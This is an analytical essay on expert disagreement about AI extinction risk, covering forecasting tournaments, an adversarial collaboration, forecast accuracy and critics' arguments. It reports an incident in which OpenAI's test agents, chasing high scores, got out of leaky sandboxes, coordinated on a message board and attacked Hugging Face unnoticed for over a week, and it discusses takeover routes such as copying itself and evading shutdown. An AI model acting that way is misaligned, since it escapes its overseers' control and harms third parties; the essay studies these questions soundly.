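From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to bring experts to agreement through argument. The 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts on these or related subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events over months or a few years.

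The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage, the organizers combined expert teams with superforecaster teams, so each side had to answer the other. Finally, each team read the reasoning of another team that had worked on the same questions, and its members could revise their forecasts one last time.

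The organizers offered money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can wait until 2100 for a prize, so for questions about that year, participants also predicted each other's answers and earned rewards for being right. This gave people a reason to understand the other side even when they thought it was wrong.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion between AI experts and superforecasters did not materially move either side. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity over a period of a few years, the medians were 12% and 2.1%.

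This is strange if both sides were updating properly, because two people who trust each other's judgment equally should each move toward the other when they learn that they disagree. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they run no risk of being embarrassed by the right answer. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

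That explanation may be right about the concerned, but the superforecasters won't be embarrassed over their 0.38% estimate either. Each side may also have trusted the other's judgment less than its own. Experts could think superforecasters knew too little about AI, while superforecasters could think experts had no forecasting record. Each side would then discount the other's opinion without considering itself unreasonable.

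The participants may not have been typical of their groups. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged when it announced the results that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts from outside that movement might have started closer to the superforecasters, but that wouldn't explain why the participants' views stayed so far apart.

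### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, this time with people it had chosen because they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes this study, in which opponents worked together using methods they had agreed on in advance. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

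For eight weeks, the skeptics and the concerned participants read background material, wrote to one another, met on video calls and revised their forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's mind on the larger dispute. They focused on questions that would have an answer by 2030.

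The median skeptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Many said the project's arguments weren't why they had moved. The skeptics' change corresponds to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and the concerned participants' change to a ratio of 0.75, both of which are weak. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

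The institute tested whether misunderstanding explained the disagreement and found moderate evidence that it didn't. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. So at least among people willing to spend 30 hours or more on the subject, understanding the other side doesn't lead to agreement.

The two groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The skeptics also gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years.

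They differed mainly over when and how. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450. Skeptics doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that lead to extinction, thought that killing everyone would be hard even for a very capable AI, and were more confident that society would respond in time.

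These forecasts rested on different ideas about how the world works. Skeptics usually reasoned that big changes take a long time, so a sudden end to humanity is unlikely. The concerned group reasoned from the example of humans, a more intelligent species whose arrival on most continents drove many large mammals extinct. The two groups also disagreed about whether to trust an argument with many steps.

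These worldviews are hard to test because each side can point to real history. Large changes are usually slow, and *Homo sapiens* did wipe out other species. We can't tell from these precedents alone which one fits AI.

Agreement about the next thousand years is also less useful in practice than it seems. A person who expects trouble in the 25th century can support the same research as someone who expects it in 2045, but has little reason to support a halt this decade.

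### One crux in numbers

One of the strongest cruxes was whether the nonprofit METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Skeptics said a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory had. Concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

The Forecasting Research Institute judged a crux by how much its answer should narrow the gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant. The median pair's estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by 22.7 percentage points. They could expect the answer to this question to close about 1.2 points of that gap, or 5%.

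The figure is so low partly because a person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Suppose both people gave the same chance to METR finding such a system, and the concerned person would remain the more worried one whatever the answer. Neither expects their own estimate to change on average, so they can't expect the gap between them to change on average either. If one answer would narrow the gap, the other would widen it enough to compensate. A crux like this can be expected to bring people together only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

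The table shows one way to get a result like the published one. Only the 22.7-point gap comes from the study, and the other figures are invented to fit it. The concerned person thinks there is a 60% chance that METR will find such a system, and the skeptic thinks there is a 20% chance.

| | Now | If METR finds such a system | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person's estimate | 22.8% | 25% | 19.5% |
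| Skeptic's estimate | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.025% |
| Gap, in points | 22.7 | 24.6 | 19.5 |

Each person's current estimate is the average of their two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely they think each is. For the skeptic, for example, 0.2 × 0.4% + 0.8 × 0.025% = 0.1%. An onlooker who gives the finding a 40% chance, midway between the two people's probabilities, would expect a gap of 0.4 × 24.6 + 0.6 × 19.5, or about 21.5 points, which is 1.2 points smaller than the current gap.

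In this example, the dangerous finding widens the gap in percentage points, because the concerned person's estimate rises by 2.2 points and the skeptic's by only 0.3. But the skeptic's estimate has quadrupled, which is a much larger response to the evidence, and the ratio between the two estimates has fallen from 228 to about 63. So a figure of 5% partly reflects how far apart 0.1% and 20% are, and doesn't mean that the evidence would change no one's estimate.

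The Hugging Face incident probably doesn't settle this crux, because it didn't show whether the agents could have survived a determined attempt to shut them down.

Other cruxes were often important to only one side. Questions about alignment mattered most to the concerned, while skeptics cared more about whether AI would help create lethal technologies or visibly seek power. Good news about alignment research might therefore reassure the concerned without affecting skeptics. Two popular subjects, AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities, were weak cruxes for both groups.

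In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg (2025) presents the collaboration as a way to explore the method's limits. The sample was tiny, and the institute had picked people with extreme disagreements. People with more moderate views might have changed their minds more, and so might people who hadn't already defended a position.

### Whose forecasts came true

Thirty-eight of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall.

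But the experts did better on AI, though they too had expected slower progress. Three questions were about scores on mathematics and language tests, and a fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For a gold medal by 2025, which AI achieved that July, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The forecasters had been too optimistic about carbon capture, so they didn't expect slow progress in every technology.

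These results are evidence that the experts understood AI progress better than the superforecasters did. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the correct outcome about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the questions were independent, the four ratios could be multiplied to give about 65, which would be strong evidence. But all four depended on whether language models would improve faster than expected, so the true combined ratio is probably nearer to 4 than to 65.

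The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also examines whether individuals who were accurate in the short run had different views of the long run, and finds no clear relationship. The accuracy scores are therefore little help in deciding whose p(doom) to adopt.

AI continued to beat expectations. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had generally been too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

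Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he joined another of the institute's forecasting panels and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was bolder than most of the panel's, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that he had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

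Todd had an interest in this conclusion, because critics had accused him of repeating company hype when he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But anyone can check most of the forecasts he cites. They also weaken the case for dismissing the companies' claims about future capabilities as marketing, because the executives were more accurate than forecasters who, unlike them, had no motive to exaggerate.

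Some people who worry about AI made the opposite mistake and overestimated the speed of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over its own development and becoming superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the people behind the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed, and later revised this to about 75%. The result depends on the averaging method, since the median for individual predictions was 84%. Even so, progress was much faster than most forecasters had expected.

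The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. A single verdict of "too fast" or "too slow" can therefore hide errors in both directions. The same is true of Todd's forecasts, since he thinks he may have overestimated the industry's revenue for 2026.

### Why accurate forecasts of progress don't settle the risk

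The risk of catastrophe depends on whether advanced AI arrives and on what happens if it does. The scores are mostly evidence about the first question, so being right about progress doesn't necessarily mean someone is right about catastrophe.

In the adversarial collaboration, disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming explains little of the disagreement about catastrophe. A skeptic with the median answers would give a 90% chance to powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.12% chance to catastrophe. If that person became certain that powerful AI was coming and changed nothing else, their estimate of catastrophe would rise to 0.13%. The same change would move a concerned person with the median answers from 20% to about 23%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of more than 150.

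Faster progress does give skeptics reason to reconsider their forecasts. If AI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it. The skeptics' confidence also came partly from expecting slow change, and in 2022 the median superforecaster didn't expect AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad until 2035. That forecast was ten years too late, and anyone who made it should be less sure about 2450. How much less sure depends on how heavily they relied on slow progress, which only they can say.

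The record also partly supports the skeptics. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. AI systems could solve famous problems in mathematics but had not yet transformed the economy. This fits the skeptics' view that the world changes slowly even when a technology changes quickly, although the effects may only be late.

Forecasting a test score also takes different skills from forecasting a catastrophe. New benchmark results come out every few months, so a forecaster can learn from mistakes and extend a trend. Todd corrected two errors this way and became more accurate by the end of 2025. Forecasters can't practice this way on human extinction. The executives who predicted AI's progress fairly well have shown that they know what they are building, but not that they can judge whether people will be able to stop it.

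Forecasts about control would be a better test, and a few of them can be settled soon. A skeptic and a concerned person could each write down how likely they think it is that METR will find that a system can avoid shutdown, and that Ajeya Cotra is right that the best agents will be able to run a hidden operation inside their own developer by the end of February 2027. They would at least learn which of them better understands the part of the argument they disagree about.

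## The reasons critics give for rejecting the warnings

Critics often give several reasons at once for rejecting a warning, and the reasons need different answers. For example, in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun said that OpenAI's sandboxes, the isolated environments for its tests, were "leaky and horribly designed," and he called Dario Amodei "completely deluded." A security engineer could check the claim about the sandboxes, but the remark about Amodei is a dismissal because it doesn't address his argument.

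### Which step the technical critics reject

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: a superintelligent AI would be able to destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. Refuting any one of these premises blocks the book's conclusion, although only casting doubt on one still leaves some risk.

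LeCun mainly rejects the second premise. He told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the headline were about the rogue-agent incidents, which he blamed on poor oversight and design and called "totally preventable." In his view, the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do." According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he also argued in Seoul on October 12 that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so a system able to dominate humanity can't suddenly appear.

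Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI even though he describes the machines in nearly the same way as LeCun. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that the machines' main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them. He fears that even if nobody intends harm, they "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people." LeCun can take comfort in obedient machines because people can set better goals and build stronger sandboxes, but Hinton is alarmed that a system can pursue the goal it was given by means its owner would never have allowed.

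The Hugging Face incident fits Hinton's version better. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone on test problems, and they did what the company had asked only in that they pursued a high score. LeCun is probably right that better isolation would have prevented the attack, but OpenAI had every reason to isolate its agents properly and still didn't. LeCun told Forlini that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity, a weakness that an OpenAI safety researcher had just named as a main reason AI might do great harm.

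LeCun also said in Seoul that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, but he made an exception for mathematics and software. Breaking into a computer system is software work, and the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed mostly expected the automation of AI research to begin with programming. By late 2026 AI had also solved famous open problems in mathematics. So even by LeCun's description, AI was already strong in the fields that matter most to the argument about recursive self-improvement. His doubts carry more weight against scenarios in which AI has to act in the physical world, which he thinks today's systems understand poorly.

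Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, disputes the first premise. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), written two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, he accepts that AI already does harm, that Coxon is a credible witness to what insiders believe, and that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day. He denies that they are trying to take over now or will be soon. His strongest point is that a motive and great intelligence would not be enough to kill every human being. Somebody has to explain how the machines would do it, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He thinks those who are worried underestimate people and know nothing about how wars work.

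Yudkowsky often answers this kind of objection with a chess analogy. A beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing how, and we can expect a superintelligent machine to win without knowing its plan. The analogy shows that a missing plan isn't proof of safety. But it assumes that the more intelligent side nearly always wins, and stronger sides have lost real wars. Killing everyone is also much harder than winning. Marcus's objection is therefore a reason to think extinction less likely, though how much less is hard to estimate. It is a weaker argument against existential risk as a whole, because people could survive but permanently lose control of their future.

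Part of the dispute is about dates. Marcus's title denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030, while Coxon said that insiders believe it *could* do so by the end of the decade. Someone can reject the first claim and still see a 1% chance of it happening, which many people would consider intolerable. Marcus tells readers they needn't worry about that scenario, so he evidently puts the chance very low. But he wants action on other dangers. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in October Marcus predicted loss of life and said that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks were enough. On policy, he is closer to Coxon than to LeCun.

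Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, rejects the argument Hinton gives for superintelligence. In an interview with Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he summarizes it as the claim that we have worked out how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon, and can get exponential growth by copying it many times and combining what the copies learn. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," he says. The first step is certainly doubtful, but Hinton hardly needs it, because his case also rests on how much current models know. Copying is routine, since developers run many copies of one model every day. Whether pooled learning would lead to runaway growth is unsettled, so Jordan's doubt about that step is reasonable. His complaint that Hinton has never built a company offering real services is irrelevant to all of the steps.

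A more philosophical objection is that the argument builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, but Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that these are separate abilities. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take without driving the car. Steering also requires feedback, memory, persistent goals and some means of acting. This is a good criticism of the definition, but it is less reassuring about the systems of 2026, because developers now deliberately add those features. OpenAI's agents had tools, used a message board to share notes, and pursued one goal for days.

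### How often speakers use each argument

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, between April 2018 and March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and the rest neutral. Each conclusion rests on at least one chain of premises, and the researchers grouped chains that relied on the same mechanism. The reasons in this section were among the most common on how fast AI will advance and whether people can control it.

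| Side | Line of reasoning | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | No credible near-term path leads to superintelligence | 10 | 10 |
| Optimistic | AI didn't evolve, so it lacks the drive to dominate | 6 | 5 |
| Optimistic | A truly intelligent system wouldn't pursue one goal at any cost | 4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | Human oversight and safeguards can manage the risk | 4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | Rival AI systems would keep one another in check | 3 | 2 |
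| Pessimistic | A superintelligence with the wrong goals eliminates humanity | 14 | 12 |
| Pessimistic | Technology in general outruns human control | 11 | 10 |
| Pessimistic | Self-improving AI escapes human control | 10 | 10 |
| Pessimistic | AI progress outpaces safety work | 9 | 9 |

The most common optimistic argument is about timing. It is also the argument most likely to become outdated, because it stops applying once there is a credible path to advanced AI. All of the interviews took place before the summer of 2026, and some of the ten speakers who made this argument may have dropped it since. If LeCun's argument about evolved drives is right, it holds at any date. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a system could want to stay on without having evolved that drive.

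Koçak and colleagues also paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones to find where they first disagreed. About 40% of these root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present or past facts, and 11% about values. Facts were a much larger share of the premises, at 39%. For example, LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether defenders could keep up with hostile AI. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block it as a spam filter blocks junk mail, with defenders catching up after each new attack, as they have before. Yampolskiy answers that they could not catch up after an attack that caused extinction.

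So their disagreement depends on whether people could recover from the first really serious failure. The Hugging Face attack was recoverable, but Yampolskiy could expect that of a system far weaker than the ones he fears, so the attack is little evidence for either view over the other.

The counts describe guests chosen by the host of one show, and a popular argument isn't necessarily a strong one. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation. Their review covered what speakers had said, but not the models' judgments about where two speakers disagreed.

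### Human error and chances to intervene

Some critics accept that superintelligence may come and argue that ordinary precautions will be enough. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild two arguments of this kind from interviews and opinion pieces. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so a reader might expect the paper to be hard on the critics. But it sets out every premise, and anyone can check the replies. They call the first one the argument from human frailty, and in shortened form it runs like this:

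1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness or poor judgment.
2. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk.
3. People have other good reasons to reduce them.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

LeCun's and Jordan's complaints about OpenAI's engineering support the first two steps. Swoboda and colleagues agree that fixing familiar failings would reduce many serious risks, but they reject the last step, because people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, someone who had thought hard about agents working together against their overseers would have been more likely to see why the messages OpenAI's staff noticed in May mattered.

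The first premise is also too broad to be useful if every disaster counts as a human failing once we trace the decisions back far enough. It would then be true of all technology and wouldn't help us decide what to fix.

The second argument is that people would have several chances to stop a superintelligent AI before it could threaten humanity. On this view, they would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy or hand it dangerous weapons, and then fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk, mostly from malicious use.

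Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a rogue superintelligence would depend on people for power, chips and maintenance, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and so would have reason to keep us alive until machines ran the entire economy. The article grants that misuse of AI could cause mass death and that extinction through a rogue superintelligence is "not an impossibility."

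Swoboda and colleagues answer that the later checkpoints would fail. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and store copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but doubt that people would recognize a dangerous system in time or agree to stop. No leading developer joined the pause that the 2023 letter called for.

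A weakness in their answer about the later checkpoints is that they define a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, so it follows almost automatically that people lose. If LeCun is right that progress is gradual, systems would be better than people at some things and worse at others for a long time, and most of the useful checkpoints would fall in that period. The strength of the checkpoint argument therefore depends on how strong the case for gradual progress is.

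Events in the summer of 2026 gave both sides some support. Schmidt had expected people to notice, but nobody at OpenAI did for more than a week. Once staff looked, however, they were able to begin stopping the runs. In September several chief executives also endorsed a slowdown, which none of their companies had done in 2023, though it is much easier to agree that everyone should slow down than to do it.

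### Whether the warnings sell the product

The objections so far don't depend on who gives the warning, but many critics start from the fact that some of the people warning about AI also sell it. Vice's *cyber big tech wants you to think ai will kill us all* applies Lee Vinsel's idea of criti-hype to AI and suggests that people tell you a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something." But a warning is criti-hype only if its claims are exaggerated, and showing that requires a technical argument like those LeCun and Marcus offer.

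Richard Seymour argues forcefully in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the more careful claim that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, and that the worries of Coxon and Amodei help to sell AI, "intentional or not." A technology powerful enough to cause extinction sounds worth a trillion dollars, and it also sounds capable of everyday tasks such as answering email.

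Serazio's claim is about the effect of the warnings, so proof that Coxon is sincere wouldn't refute it. The warnings could also attract money and still be true. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, simply dismisses the warnings with a claim about motive: "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." The same charge applies at least as well to Messer's own promise of "the most magical age in human history," which could be used to advertise AI.

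The evidence about how the warnings affect the industry is mixed. Marcus says that investors put in billions more whenever worried people warn of extinction. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. LeCun thinks the warnings are bad for the industry and calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine." He and Marcus could both be right if the warnings excite investors but frighten customers. AI companies seem to prefer reassurance when they advertise to the public. In the more than 70 television commercials for AI that Serazio examined in his own research, the products organize book clubs, write children's fan letters and help with eulogies.

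Some critics also call the warnings insincere. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself." If the industry had invented the danger to sell products, the worry should have started with the products. But Turing, Wiener and Good raised the main fears between 1951 and 1965, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed them before OpenAI existed. The companies have certainly given these older fears a much larger audience.

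If the people giving the warnings were insincere, they should also sound less worried in private than in public. Coxon reported the opposite, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear. This is one former employee's testimony, but Evan Hubinger supported the claim that people at Anthropic hold these beliefs, and Marcus, who has no wish to flatter the companies, accepts that at least some of them do.

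Resignations are weaker evidence than they look. Jordan points out that people who leave AI companies claim to give up money but already have their stock options. That is a fair reason to doubt how much they sacrifice, but it doesn't show that they are lying, and anyone who keeps shares in a company has some reason not to frighten its customers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, took a clearer financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign its departure agreement, although he expected to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take the equity back.

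Share prices can't settle the matter either. In early October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still considering public offerings, so neither had publicly traded shares. If other technology shares fell after a warning, that would suggest the warning was bad advertising, but it wouldn't show what the person who gave it believed.

Companies that warn about AI have the hardest time explaining why they keep building it. In 2023 Marcus asked why anyone who truly believed in existential risk would work on AI at all (Taipei Times, 2023). The usual answer is that someone less careful would build it otherwise. A person can sincerely believe that, but it is also a very convenient belief for an AI company. By 2026 Marcus was no longer mainly questioning whether such people were sincere. He found it terrifying that they could hold these fears and still talk themselves into continuing.

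If many of the warnings are marketing, they are weaker evidence of danger, but they aren't evidence that AI is safe. Suppose a sincere executive would issue a warning 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 3. If all executives are sincere, someone who starts with a 2% estimate that the danger is real should move to about 6% after hearing a warning from one of them. If half would issue the warning whatever they believed, the chance of hearing it from a randomly chosen executive is 80% if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't. The ratio falls to about 1.3, and the same person should move only to about 2.6%. If every executive were insincere, the ratio would be 1 and the person should stay at 2%.

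Other critics attack the warners' judgment instead of their honesty. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people in the industry have been wrong and that working in it makes them less reliable. But in Todd's comparison of forecasts, company leaders predicted AI's capabilities better than superforecasters and the public did. Ball's complaint is stronger for predictions about society, where insiders have shown no special skill. Talking Points Memo's Josh Marshall adds, in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, that the warners put probabilities on extinction without any basis for calculating them. That is a good reason to distrust the numbers, but Marshall doesn't take it as a reason to ignore the danger, and he warns fellow critics on the left against reflexively dismissing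 it.

Past false alarms are also a reason for some doubt. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls failed predictions from Malthus to the Y2K computer bug, and notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010." A forecaster who made that prediction deserves less deference. Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Yudkowsky's record is also little reason to doubt Hinton or Bengio, who came to worry only after decades of working on AI. Y2K is a questionable example of a false alarm, since programmers spent years fixing the code before the date arrived.

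### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He expected AI to keep improving quickly, and that made him afraid. He compared AI to a mysterious creature that people were pretending was a simple machine. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting startups.

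Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture dismisses Clark's essay without answering it, because Sacks said nothing about whether AI behaves in ways its makers don't understand. The accusation is still worth checking as a claim about lobbying. Large companies can often afford compliance costs that would ruin a small rival, so a company that wanted regulatory capture would favor rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic had just supported California's SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold makes the law a poor way to hold back startups, though Anthropic could still benefit in subtler ways, such as by having the law require what it already does.

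The 2026 calls for a slowdown are harder to judge. A company that feared catastrophe would want everyone to slow down, but so would a company that was ahead and wanted to stay there. Jordan calls the calls "theater" and says the companies want total control over how they are regulated. The details of what a company will accept are a better test of its motives than a general call for a slowdown. A company that accepts outside inspectors with the power to stop its training runs is giving up control that a company seeking regulatory capture would try to keep.

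Critics of the warnings have financial interests too. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, so a slowdown could cost the company a great deal. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) takes its title from his comment about the AI leaders and reports that he put the chance of AI doomsday at 0%. If a financial interest were enough reason to reject Amodei's warning, it would also be enough to reject Huang's reassurance. Huang also told CBS News that the predictions weren't based on science (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). That is the start of an argument, but a reader would need the rest to judge it. The 0% figure can't be part of that argument if he means it literally, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by, so no evidence could change his mind.

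Distrust of AI companies can also lead people to take the danger more seriously. Eight days before Seymour's article, Jacobin published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which argues that AI does pose existential risks and that managing them means confronting the industry's power. It counts extreme disruption of the labor market as an existential risk, so Lovely and Seymour may disagree less than they seem to. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* accepts the companies' warnings and asks why anyone lets them have such power. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) tells readers of The Nation to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation.

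### Distraction from present harms

Critics who focus on present harms most often complain that talk of extinction takes attention away from what AI is doing now. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that such talk misdirects both opposition and regulation. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that overstating what AI can do encourages people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and to trust its answers when they are wrong. If so, exaggerated warnings cause harm directly, even if they don't distract anyone from present harms.

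Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the usual version of the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies present risk as a future problem, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from today's real harms.

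The paper finds little support for the first premise. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they did so by playing down risks. AI companies also respond to present harms that threaten their brands. In 2024, Google took an image generator offline because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate. That year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes, a present harm, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The second premise fails if attention to one risk increases attention to others, as the paper suggests it often does. But the paper concedes that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing about loss of control.

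This shows that critics haven't proved their case, though they may still be right. We can't tell from a few examples from 2023 and 2024 what would have happened without the warnings. An experiment can give better evidence by comparing people who saw a warning with people who didn't.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments online with a total of 10,800 participants and published the results in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

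This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that fear of extinction crowds out other fears. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage like that of autumn 2026, because the participants saw only headlines. It also leaves out legislators and funders, whose attention is most scarce. People can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, but a legislative committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two causes.

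Critics who say the warnings divert money and attention from AI's present harms have to say what would have happened without the warnings. Marcus estimates that people worried about advanced AI have raised close to a billion dollars. Donors who gave because they feared extinction might otherwise have given to work on pandemics or nuclear war, not biased hiring software. To test whether the warnings diverted legislators, someone could count hearings and bills on each subject before and after September 2026 and compare states where the warnings received different amounts of coverage.

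The argument that existential risk distracts from present harms is about priorities, so it can be right even if the risk is real, but it can't show that the risk is small. Critics who call extinction a "fantasy" and then call it a distraction assume what LeCun, Marcus and Jordan try to establish. The argument also has less force against measures that address both present harms and existential risk. Requiring AI companies to report serious incidents and pay for the damage they cause helps patients harmed by a faulty diagnostic system, and it would have helped Hugging Face.

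## Social and psychological explanations of dismissal and of concern

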